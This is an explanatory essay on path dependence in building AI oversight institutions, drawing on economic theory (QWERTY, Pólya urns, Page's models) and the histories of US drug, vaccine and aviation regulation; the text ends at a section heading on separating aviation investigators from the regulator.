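# Path dependence in the order that AI safety institutions and capacities are built

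## What does it mean for the order of institutions to matter?

Path dependence is a process in which earlier events change which later outcomes are possible or likely, even after the original causes of those events have gone. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a technology can stay in use long after the reasons for adopting it have disappeared. Political scientists then used it to explain why countries facing similar problems keep very different institutions. The idea is relevant to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are now setting up the bodies and rules they will use to oversee AI, one piece at a time. One country may hire people to test AI models and write a law later, while another may pass the law first and then look for people to do the testing. The order matters if it leads the two countries to end up with different systems of oversight.

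The policies at issue mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### Four candidates for the first step

Evaluation capacity is the staff, methods, computing power and access needed to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) calls the world's leading institution for AI testing. Incident reporting is a voluntary or compulsory system for recording harms and near misses. Licensing bars an activity or product until a public authority permits it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused, which courts enforce after the event.

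| Capacity | What goes in | What comes out | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Access to models, skilled staff, computing power | Measurements of models, and better ways of measuring | Incident reports, to show which tests predict real harm; a licensing law, if developers refuse access |
| Incident reporting | Accounts from developers, users and victims | A record of what went wrong and how often | Evaluators who can work out why a model failed |
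| Licensing | Applications, with evidence of safety | Permits, refusals and conditions | Evaluators to check the evidence; incident reports to correct the conditions |
| Liability | Claims by injured people, with proof of cause and fault | Compensation, and precedents about how careful a developer must be | Test results and incident records as evidence |

Licensing requires the most capacity, because an authority that cannot check an application must either trust the applicant or turn everyone away. Testing is legally the easiest to start, since a minister can often fund a team without a new statute, but the team then has to ask developers for access. Courts can hear a claim without a specialist agency, but they need a standard of care, which is the level of precaution they use to judge whether a defendant was negligent. For a new technology, somebody has to work out that level.

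The capacities can also interfere with each other. A developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. A licensing office and a testing institute may compete for the same few engineers. This interference matters more for the question of order than the ways the four help each other.

### From keyboards to governments

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard, whose keys Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1880s rival designs had no typebars to jam, and the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of that decade. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David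 attributed this partly to the need for a typist's training to match an employer's machine. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn made the training more valuable. Retraining people was also becoming more expensive while refitting machines was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers of other designs adapted their machines to the typists.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a general model of such contests. Buyers arrive in random order, half of them preferring technology A and half technology B, and each technology becomes more valuable to buyers as more people adopt it. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the numbers from Arthur's 1989 version. A buyer who prefers A initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and a buyer who prefers B does the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology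 add 1 to its value. At first the technologies' shares fluctuate. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even buyers who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. This is lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it is more burdensome than keeping it, even if a better one exists. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences but not their order of arrival could not have predicted the winner.

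Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. He used Arthur's four sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. He then added features specific to government. Laws bind people who would rather opt out. Officeholders can rewrite the rules to strengthen their own position. The results of a policy are hard to judge, so mistakes persist. A politician who changes course faces the drawbacks now, while a successor gets the benefits. Legislators sometimes make a law hard to repeal on purpose because they expect to lose power.

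Pierson confined the term path dependence to self-reinforcing processes. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, defined it more broadly. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes passages in which Mahoney requires the starting event to be contingent, meaning that prior conditions cannot explain it, and allows two kinds of sequence to follow. A self-reinforcing sequence reproduces an institution over a long period. A reactive sequence is a chain of events in which each causes the next, and later events may well reverse earlier ones. A licensing law would start a self-reinforcing sequence if it created a profession of inspectors with a stake in keeping the law, and a reactive sequence if it was so strict that it provoked its own repeal.

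Both accounts give special importance to the critical juncture, a short period when several institutional choices are open and the one taken has lasting effects. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to bring one about and to magnify pre-existing differences in law and administration.

### Acting early and acting in order

History can matter even if order does not. Order dependence is the stronger claim that the same events in a different order would have led to a different outcome. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) showed that the field's favourite example does not support this claim.

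The Pólya urn illustrates how order can matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. Over many draws the share of red settles, but it can settle anywhere, such as 63 per cent in one run and 20 per cent in the next. Pierson used the urn to explain increasing returns and concluded that sequence is crucial in such a process.

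Page replied with an example in which three draws from an urn yield two reds and a blue. Whether the order is red-red-blue, red-blue-red or blue-red-red, the urn then holds three red balls and two blue ones. The chance of red on the fourth draw is therefore 3/5 in each case, and the chances for every later draw are also the same. The three orders are equally likely, at 1/12 each. Page called this dependence on counts alone "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and kept the name path dependence for processes in which order can make a difference.

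Pierson was still partly right, because intervening early has more effect. If someone could force the first draw to come out red, the expected long-run share of red would rise from 50 to about 67 per cent. Forcing the tenth draw instead, when the urn already holds eleven balls, would raise it only to about 54 per cent. This is a reason to act early on AI, but it is not by itself a reason to do one thing before another.

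A small change in the rules makes order matter. Another of Page's urns starts with one red ball and one blue. The first draw adds one ball of the color drawn, the second adds two, the third adds four, and so on. Drawing red then blue leaves two red balls and three blue, while drawing blue then red leaves three red and two blue. The chance of drawing red next is 2/5 in the first case and 3/5 in the second, because a draw's effect depends on when it occurs.

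Page's other family of models is closer to how government works. A decision maker considers proposals one at a time, approves each if it adds value to what already exists, and cannot undo an approval. In an invented example, a testing institute is worth 3 and a licensing office is worth 4, but running both reduces their combined value by 5 because they compete for the same engineers. If the government considers the institute first, it builds it. The licensing office would then add 4 minus 5, or -1, so the government rejects it. If the government considers the licensing office first, it builds that and rejects the institute. The order therefore determines which institution the country gets, and considering the institute first leaves the country with the less valuable one.

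The order matters in this example only because the proposals compete with each other. Page proved that if proposals only help each other, a government can follow a rule that reaches the best set in any order, as long as it is willing to reconsider proposals it rejected. For example, three projects that each lose 5 alone, but gain 6 for every pair, would fail if considered one at a time and pass as a package with a net gain of 3. The mutual needs in the table above are therefore a reason to build all four capacities, but they don't by themselves give us reason to think the order has lasting effects. The scarcity of engineers, money and legislative time is a much better reason to think so.

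In that model, the next decision depends on which institutions exist, regardless of the order in which they were created. Page showed that order can make two countries with identical institutions differ only if the effect of one institution on another grows or fades with time.

Suppose Country X founds a testing institute and passes a licensing law five years later. By then its testers know which tests are informative, so the drafters write the licence conditions in terms of test results. Country Y passes its licensing law first. It has no tests to refer to, so the drafters choose things an official can check on paper, such as the amount of computing used in training or the existence of a risk plan. Firms hire compliance staff to produce the documents, consultants sell templates, and courts settle what the conditions mean. When Country Y founds its own institute five years later, it has the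 same two institutions as Country X, but its testers serve a system organised around documents. Country Y could still rewrite the conditions, but doing so has become harder every year. The example is invented, and real governments may not behave this way, but it illustrates the claim that the order in which institutions are built affects how they work, and that this effect becomes harder, though not impossible, to reverse.

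### How one institution shapes the next

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effect of an existing policy on the interests, expertise and expectations that shape the next one. The term covers several mechanisms, some of which meet Page's condition better than others.

Expertise meets this condition easily because it builds up over years. People who have spent five years testing models can draft a rule that will withstand challenges from developers' lawyers, and a country that starts late cannot make up those five years by spending money. Data also accumulate over years, and nobody can go back to record incidents that were missed. The first reporting form also fixes what counts as an incident, and later users who want comparable figures have a reason to keep it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, made the general point by comparing an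 organisation's information channels and codes to highly durable capital assets.

Legal categories work more abruptly. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. American social media platforms at first removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific law covered only the copyright complaints. Which victims got help therefore depended on copyright rules that lawmakers had written for other problems.

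Policies also create groups that profit from them. Perhaps the clearest case is Jacob Hacker's history of American health care, which Page retells. Franklin Roosevelt obtained public pensions in the New Deal but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, temporary wage controls, which were not intended as health policy, stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so firms competed for workers by offering health cover. Unions and employees came to expect it. Medical care developed around employers as customers, which made individual plans less attractive. In AI, the equivalent beneficiaries might be auditors, insurers, or developers that already hold a licence and would welcome rules that made it hard for newcomers to get one.

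Grandfathering, the exemption of products or firms already on the market when a rule is made, depends on order. If a licensing law exempts every model released before a certain date, it does not cover the models that developers released while legislators were working on other matters.

Trust between developers and testers could help or hinder later oversight. Developers that have shared models with a testing team for years without leaks may be less resistant to a legal duty to share them. But a team that depends on developers' goodwill may grow reluctant to criticise them, and that habit may outlast the arrangement. *Choosing a future based on the past* (Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page, 2015) models a similar process, in which context affects both how an institution performs and which institutions a society later chooses.

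The last mechanism is the use of a political opening. After a scandal or an election, a legislature may have time for only one AI bill. Page lists a president's political capital among the constraints that make one choice exclude another. A modest bill may therefore use up the opening, since its supporters can now say they have dealt with the problem. It may also create an agency that lobbies for a stronger bill next time, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that timing matters as much as content in AI regulation, because trajectories become hard to reverse. Even if that is right, it is a reason to act early, as in the urn example, and doesn't establish what a government should do first.

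### How institutions change despite lock-in

Lock-in makes institutions hard to change, but people change them more often than the keyboard story suggests. Wolfgang Streeck, a sociologist, and Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist, described several ways in which institutions change gradually. In layering, legislators keep an old rule and add new ones on top, as when a government attaches a duty to test AI models to an existing product safety law. In drift, a rule stays the same while the conditions around it change. A licensing threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would drift if developers learned to get the same capabilities with less. In conversion, officials turn an existing body to a new purpose, so that an institute founded to study one set of risks works on another.

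These processes make the first choice matter less. A government that began badly can use layering to repair the damage, but drift can also weaken institutions that started well while everyone believes the problem is being handled.

The ergodic theorem, which Page discusses, also limits claims about the very long run. If a system has a finite number of possible states, the odds of moving between them do not change, and it can get from any state to any other, then it tends to the same long-run pattern wherever it began. History can still decide what happens this year and next. In a variant of the urn that adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, a colour that gets ahead becomes less likely to be drawn, and the shares always end up equal. Much of democratic politics may work similarly, with each victory rousing the losing side. A claim that the first AI institution will fix the final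 shape of regulation therefore needs much more support than a claim about the next five years. It has to be shown that some alternative has become unreachable, or that the first choice altered the odds of later change.

### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have pressed the best-known objection since 1990. They distinguish three kinds of case. In the first, history determines which of several equally good options people adopt, such as which side of the road they drive on. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people missed a better option that they could have known about and chosen. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a real failure only in the third case, which they think hardly ever happens.

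Another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, compares two technologies. Technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B improves faster. After thirty adoptions each would give 13, and after ninety B would give 31 and A 19. In Arthur's model each newcomer considers only the current payoff, so everyone chooses A and nobody finds out how good B could have been. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that B's owner would see the opportunity, sell below cost until B caught up, and recover the money afterwards.

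They also challenged the keyboard example. They found that the trials showing large gains from the rival Dvorak layout were unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its European relatives were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Puffert points out that the critics never addressed David's account of who taught people to type, so QWERTY may have won through path dependence without being much of a mistake. Either way, it is a poor basis for warnings about costly error.

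The objection is weaker outside markets. As Pierson observed, nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital against the benefits it will bring in twenty years, so a legislature has no equivalent of the far-sighted owner of technology B. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative verdict to private markets and added that less is known about other settings. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) protested that he had never introduced the concept because of inefficiency. He wanted economists to recognise processes whose outcomes continue to depend on their past, whether or not those outcomes are inefficient.

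One part of the objection survives these replies and matters for AI policy. Pierson granted that in giving policy advice, as opposed to explaining the past, it is probably right to ask whether anyone could have identified the better path in advance. A minister deciding whether to fund testers or draft a licensing bill cannot wait to learn afterwards which was better. Showing that order made a difference somewhere is not enough to guide that choice. The mechanism must also be one that people could have foreseen, and its effects must run in the same direction in enough cases.

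### Evidence that would show an effect of order

Suppose a country founds a testing institute and passes a licensing law three years later. The institute may have made the law possible, but the cause may instead have been something that happened in between, such as an accident that frightened the public or a change of governing party. The same concern may also have produced both. Nagar and Eaves attribute the UK's institute to policymakers' concern about harm from AI, and that concern could lead to legislation with or without the institute.

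The most informative comparison is between countries that suffer the same shock with different institutions in place. Pierson notes that a war or a depression may have different effects depending on when in a sequence it strikes. Suppose an AI accident made headlines everywhere. If governments with testing institutes responded with test-based rules, while governments without them responded with bans or paperwork, that would be evidence that order matters. If they all passed much the same law, the accident would explain their response better than the order of their institutions would.

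Elections are another way to test whether an early institution shapes later policy. An institution has some lasting influence if it survives a government that campaigned against it, or if that government uses its definitions in new bills, but not if a new minister can easily close it within a month. Evidence can also come from periods without a crisis or a change of government. If policy then moves in the direction the earlier institution would favour, the two usual alternatives to order as an explanation are ruled out.

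Researchers can use documents and dates to trace whether an earlier institution influenced a later law. They can check whether the law copies the earlier body's definitions, whether its drafters used to work there, and whether the groups that lobbied over it formed before or after the first policy. If officials drafted a bill before an accident, the accident can't explain the bill's contents, though it may explain why the bill passed. To meet Mahoney's demand for contingency, researchers also need to look for signs that another first step was possible, such as a rival bill that narrowly failed. If only one first step was feasible, the conditions that ruled out the others may explain everything that followed.

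The ideal evidence for strict order dependence would be two similar countries that built the same institutions in opposite orders, observed after both had finished. Such pairs are scarce. Page notes that a regression without time lags, a common shortcut, can detect only the set of past events, not their order. A table of which countries have which institutions therefore will not reveal an effect of order, however many countries it covers.

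The order of institutions can matter even when countries end up with the same ones. David argued that judging how much a path-dependent process matters requires specifying the alternative history and weighing all of it, including the years in between. For example, two countries may adopt the same licensing law a decade apart. If developers released dangerous models in the meantime, the order had consequences that a comparison of the countries' final laws would miss.

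## How did US food and drug law move from labels to licences?

The United States built its controls on medicines in two different orders. For ordinary drugs, it had government chemists from 1862, a labelling law from 1906, a safety check before sale from 1938 and required proof that a drug works from 1962. For vaccines and antitoxins, it began with licences in 1902. The two systems ran side by side until 1972, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already oversaw drugs, took over vaccines. Comparing the two systems is a rough substitute for comparing two similar countries, which would be the ideal way to test whether order matters.

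### Chemists before powers

The Department of Agriculture appointed its first chemist in August 1862, and he began by studying the sugar content of grapes. *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection* (Swann, 2006) describes how his successors turned to adulteration, the practice of adding cheaper or harmful substances to a product. One of them, Peter Collier, recommended a national food and drug law in 1879, and members of Congress introduced about a hundred such bills over the next 25 years. Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist in 1883, published a ten-part study of food adulterants. From December 1902, he also fed measured doses of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to volunteers, whom a reporter named the Poison Squad.

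The government could therefore measure the problem for decades before it had any general power to act on it. Swann doubts that the measurements would have been enough to get a law passed. Even a narrow 1848 law on imported drugs passed only after people blamed bad medicines for the deaths of American troops in the war with Mexico. Passing the 1906 law took Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat-packing industry, and a coalition of women's clubs, doctors, pharmacists and state officials that Wiley had helped to assemble.

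The chemists had more influence over who would run the new system. FDA's *Harvey Wiley* points out that Congress gave enforcement to Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, rather than to the Department of Commerce or the Interior. The testers had started without powers and gained some after 44 years. Supporters of testing institutes hope for the same sequence.

### What a label law could not do

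The 1906 Food and Drugs Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs. Labels had to declare any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and alcohol. Firms did not have to show that a drug was safe or effective before selling it. The maximum fine for a first offence was $200, and courts often imposed little more than $50. One chief chemist complained that some firms treated the fines as "a license fee for doing an illegitimate business".

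In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the law further when it ruled in *United States v. Johnson*, a case about a supposed cancer cure, that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a medicine could treat. President Taft protested that the ruling put more than 150 cases in doubt. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false therapeutic claims only if they were also fraudulent, so the government had to prove what the seller believed. It failed to prove this in the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a remedy for diabetes, although Swann reports that the FDA showed in court that diabetics were dying on Banbar when insulin was available. The amendment left the basic design of the label law unchanged and lasted for 26 years.

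The best evidence that the first law constrained the second comes from Cavers, who helped to draft the second. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he recalled that the group drafting a replacement bill in 1933 was told to work within the existing administrative framework, even if that framework could not fully protect consumers. He described the FDA as "a policing organization, acting after the event". Cavers thought licensing would greatly increase protection if it were feasible, but he judged it politically impracticable and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of a comprehensive licensing system. His account therefore supports both the inherited framework and the state of the science as explanations, but it does not settle how much each contributed.

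Most of the ideas in the 1933 bill came from FDA officials, who had spent years learning what the old law did not cover. Firms in almost every congressional district opposed the bill, as did publishers worried about advertising revenue. Cavers counted only one front-page story about the bill in the *New York Times* in five years, and it was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

### The elixir and the sixty-day clock

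In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

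The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search for Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the drug because the manufacturer, Massengill, had misbranded it. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

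Senator Royal Copeland, who had sponsored the main bill since 1933, soon introduced a separate bill requiring a check on new drugs before sale. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. A House committee added a similar requirement to the main bill, which became law that June. The 1933 draft had no such requirement, so the disaster changed the law's content as well as its timing.

The delay may have mattered too. If Congress had passed the 1933 bill promptly, the country would have had a recent law in 1937 that let the FDA seize dangerous drugs but did not make firms test them first. Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened under that law too. Congress might then have been unwilling to reopen a law only three or four years old, though Copeland's separate bill passed the Senate so easily that perhaps it would have done so. If Congress would have left the law alone, the industries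 that stalled the 1933 bill brought about a stricter law than the one they were fighting. That would be order dependence in the strict sense, but the argument rests on a guess about what Congress would have done.

U.S. Congress (1938) required the maker of a new drug to file full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition and manufacturing methods. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government refused it or postponed the date, to at most 180 days after filing, so the maker did not need explicit approval. But the grounds for refusal included inadequate tests and insufficient information, so an official who had doubts about a drug could refuse the application if they acted before it took effect.

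### Thalidomide

The system then depended on the people reading the applications. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, counts 13,000 applications by 1962. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. In an interview the FDA published, she recalled that twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them part-time. Staff received a reminder on the fifty-ninth day because a drug could reach the market if somebody was "asleep at the switch", which she understood had happened once.

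Frances Kelsey's supervisors gave her the thalidomide application in September 1960 because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. She and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application, which came from the American firm Merrell. The clinical part had about thirty doctors' reports, many of which read more like testimonials than studies. The reviewers declared the application incomplete, and Merrell had to resubmit it. Each request for more information could reset the sixty-day clock, and this happened several times, as the FDA historian John Swann explained in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

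Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking thalidomide to painful nerve damage in the arms and feet. She reasoned that an embryo might be exposed to the drug for months, and asked what Merrell knew about its use in pregnancy. The firm had studied its use only in late pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

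The 1938 clause would have allowed thalidomide onto the market if the reviewers had done nothing. It kept the drug off the market because they could recognise a bad trial and the FDA had developed the practice of restarting the review period. The clause still left a large gap, in which Merrell supplied thalidomide to many more American doctors than it had listed for the FDA and told some of them not to bother much about records.

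The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments closed that gap by tightening control over trials and requiring patients' informed consent. They also required proof that a drug was effective, and they ended automatic approval, so firms had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. This was approval regulation, a form of licensing in which the permit depends on tests the developer must run.

### Did the disasters do the work?

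The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the technology industry, describes the FDA's history as a series of public scandals, each followed by a law. This is hard to dispute as an account of timing. Congress had been considering bills for 27 years by 1906 and for five years by 1938, and each time public outrage led it to pass them.

Thalidomide does less to explain the content of the 1962 law, which required proof of efficacy. The drug was unsafe, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market, so the episode gave no reason to add an efficacy requirement. That requirement was already in a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, whose hearings had begun as an inquiry into drug prices.

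In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues instead that the FDA's authority grew out of its standing with doctors, scientists, companies and legislators. Its reviewers were already asking whether drugs worked in the 1950s, because the acceptable risk of a drug depends on how much good it does. On this view, the 1962 law partly confirmed existing practice, and Congress was willing to give the FDA the power because of its reputation for competence. Kelsey's recollections fit this account. When she reviewed thalidomide under a law that mentioned only safety, she asked Merrell for better evidence of the benefits it claimed. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA's standards developed together with experimental medicine, and that cancer researchers in particular shaped its view of phased trials.

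The United States suffered much less harm from thalidomide than Britain or West Germany, but it passed the strictest law soonest. Britain, where firms had sold the drug, set up a committee in 1963 that relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, and passed a licensing law only in 1968. West Germany did not require proof of efficacy until 1976. An experienced agency and a bill that was already waiting explain the US response better than the size of the disaster does, although the three countries differed in many other ways.

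Reputation did not guarantee power, however. Wiley was at the height of his fame when Theodore Roosevelt, after an argument over saccharin, appointed a board of outside chemists to review his decisions. The FDA's reputation in 1962 also owed something to luck and publicity. *Thalidomide*, a historical study of the episode, identifies the decision to highlight Kelsey's role as a key step in turning the near miss into new powers. A different reviewer might have approved the drug, and the agency would then have gone before Congress in disgrace. The record fits the view that disasters mostly determined when Congress acted, while the agency's experience strongly influenced which powers it could request and whether it could use those it received. The new-drug clause of 1938 is the main exception.

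### Vaccines, where licences came first

In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving an antitoxin for diphtheria. The city's health board had made the antitoxin from the blood of an infected horse. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) reports that nine children in New Jersey also died, from contaminated smallpox vaccine. President Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, with almost no publicity. Rules that took effect in August 1903 required annual licences and inspections, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence (FDA, *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, 2002).

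Congress was able to license antitoxins in 1902, but the drafters of 1933 thought licensing drugs was out of reach. One likely reason for the difference is that Americans had been making diphtheria antitoxin only since about 1895, so the industry had not had time to establish itself in every congressional district, as the drug trade had. Another is that the government knew the product from making it. Parascandola, in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*, lists the federal Hygienic Laboratory among the first American producers. So this is only partly a case of licences coming before expertise, because the licensing authority already had a laboratory with expertise in antitoxins.

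The licences enlarged the Hygienic Laboratory, which inspected factories, tested products for purity and strength, and set the standards they had to meet. Parascandola credits the 1902 Act with stimulating the laboratory's research and foreshadowing its later growth into the National Institutes of Health. When the First World War cut off German supplies of arsenic-based drugs for syphilis, the government gave the laboratory the job of testing American versions because it already ran the licensing system, even though the Bureau of Chemistry was the agency responsible for drugs. This policy feedback is easier to trace than most, since the existing system explains why the work didn't go to the Bureau.

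Until 1944, the early licence covered the manufacturer's establishment, not each product. It also could not require tests that did not exist. Whooping cough vaccine, for example, had been available since 1915, with unsatisfactory results, but a government scientist, Margaret Pittman, did not develop a test of its strength until 1944. A licence of this type might not have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide, because Massengill's fault was an untested formula rather than a dirty factory.

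Half a century of licensing also did not prevent the Cutter incident of 1955, when Cutter Laboratories, a California company, sold batches of polio vaccine containing live virus. Parascandola counts 71 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths, while the FDA links more than 260 polio cases in total to the vaccine.

By 1972 both tracks had pre-market approval, laboratories and a common regulator. Starting with licences had made one track different for seventy years, but not permanently. That difference still mattered, because vaccine makers answered to an inspector with power over their licence from 1903, while a drug company could legally sell a poison until 1938 as long as the product's name was accurate.

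### Products that were there first

The order of reforms has had its longest-lasting effects on products that were already on sale when Congress changed the rules. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the effectiveness of every drug it had approved for safety alone since 1938. The agency had to hire the National Academy of Sciences to do a first assessment of more than 3,400 drugs. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures that the FDA gave to Congress. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the products, or roughly two-thirds, effective for at least one use. It estimated that for each product reviewed, five similar ones were on the market.

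That review is still going on. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision in May 2026 on a group of hormone tablets whose file dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open 64 years after the law, and the drugs they cover can stay on sale until the proceedings close.

Hall (2025) observes that nobody has had an incentive to pay for studies that would show old over-the-counter medicines to be useless. Their makers can keep earning money from them until somebody else produces that evidence, whereas a firm with a new drug must show that it works before earning anything from it.

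Food additives have a wider exemption. A 1958 law made manufacturers prove that additives were safe, but exempted substances "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Companies may decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed to require notification. *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls this a reversal of the agency's long-standing position. The proposal would still leave much of the 1958 exemption in place, and going further would take an act of Congress. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA accepts that it has no authority to require approval, so companies could keep selling an ingredient while officials review it. Companies could file a short form without the safety analysis for ingredients already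 on sale. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) notes that failing to notify would carry no penalty of its own.

In 1976 Congress passed a law that lets most new medical devices reach the market if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already sold legally. That earlier device may itself have qualified by resembling a still older one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that over five years the FDA had reviewed about 13,200 applications for low- and medium-risk devices by this route and cleared 90 per cent. The FDA had also cleared 228 high-risk devices without the full approval process, more than thirty years after Congress had promised to bring such devices under it.

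Meat inspection shows how a method can become locked in when a workforce and a statute support it. A law that Roosevelt signed on the same day as the Food and Drugs Act put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses, where they judged each carcass by sight, touch and smell. This suited the diseased animals of 1906 but could not detect bacteria. In 1996, after contaminated hamburgers had killed four children, the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to analyse their hazards and test for microbes, but it kept the old inspections too. When the department tried letting plant employees do some of the sorting, the inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the law required government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves.

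### The cost of the 1962 law

Licences that prevent disasters can also keep out good products. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the 1962 amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs. The number of new drugs, counted as chemical compounds not previously sold in the United States, fell from an average of a little over 40 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using a model based on the earlier years, Peltzman estimated that the old rate would have roughly continued without the law. He found very little offsetting gain from less money being wasted on drugs that did not work.

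Critics replied that the number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was falling before the law passed. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. Many of the missing drugs might also have been minor variants of existing ones, in which case a simple count exaggerates the loss to patients. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law clearly contributed to the decline in both countries, but the steeper American fall suggests that regulation had a substantial effect too.

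Peltzman's finding about waste is less secure. He relied largely on how doctors and patients behaved in the market, reasoning that they would stop using a drug that didn't work. The later review of older drugs looked at the medical evidence instead, and about a third of the drugs had not passed by 1984. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years.

Whatever the exact loss, it is harder to see than the harm that led to the law. Newspapers can photograph the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can identify the patients who would have taken a drug that no company developed. This makes a licensing law easier to tighten than to loosen, though loosening does happen. In 1992 Congress required drug companies to pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in 2016 it widened the faster routes to approval. Both laws still required companies to wait for the FDA's permission.

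## How did aviation come to have licences, investigators and incident reports?

The first American airlines asked for federal control, which American drug makers had spent decades resisting. In the early 1920s no federal law required a licence to fly an aeroplane, build one or sell seats in one. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) profile of the lawyer who helped to write the first aviation law, commercial operators feared chaos in the skies and pressed the government to set safety standards. The FAA, which now regulates flying, has its origins in that request. Operators probably wanted standards because a crash by one careless firm frightened passengers away from all of them, so a careful firm gained from a licence that its worst competitors could not get. Sellers of patent medicines had no such interest, because few people could tell whether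 a customer had died of a bad remedy or of the disease.

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made one official, the Secretary of Commerce, responsible for encouraging airports and research, registering aircraft and rating their airworthiness, examining pilots, writing traffic rules, and investigating accidents and publishing their causes. The duty to investigate appears in the section on promoting air commerce, not the one on regulatory powers. Congress seems to have thought of accident findings mainly as information that would help the industry grow.

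MacCracken, who ran the department's new aviation branch, issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926. Owners, pilots and mechanics already in business had until 1 May 1927 to apply for a licence, and applicants could carry on as before until 1 July. The exemption for existing operators lasted six months, while the FDA still hasn't finished reviewing the drugs it approved before 1962. Aviation was a small trade in 1926, which must have helped keep the exemption short. The Act also provided for certificates to expire and let the Secretary re-rate an aircraft at any time, so an early approval did not last indefinitely.

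### Separating the investigators from the regulator

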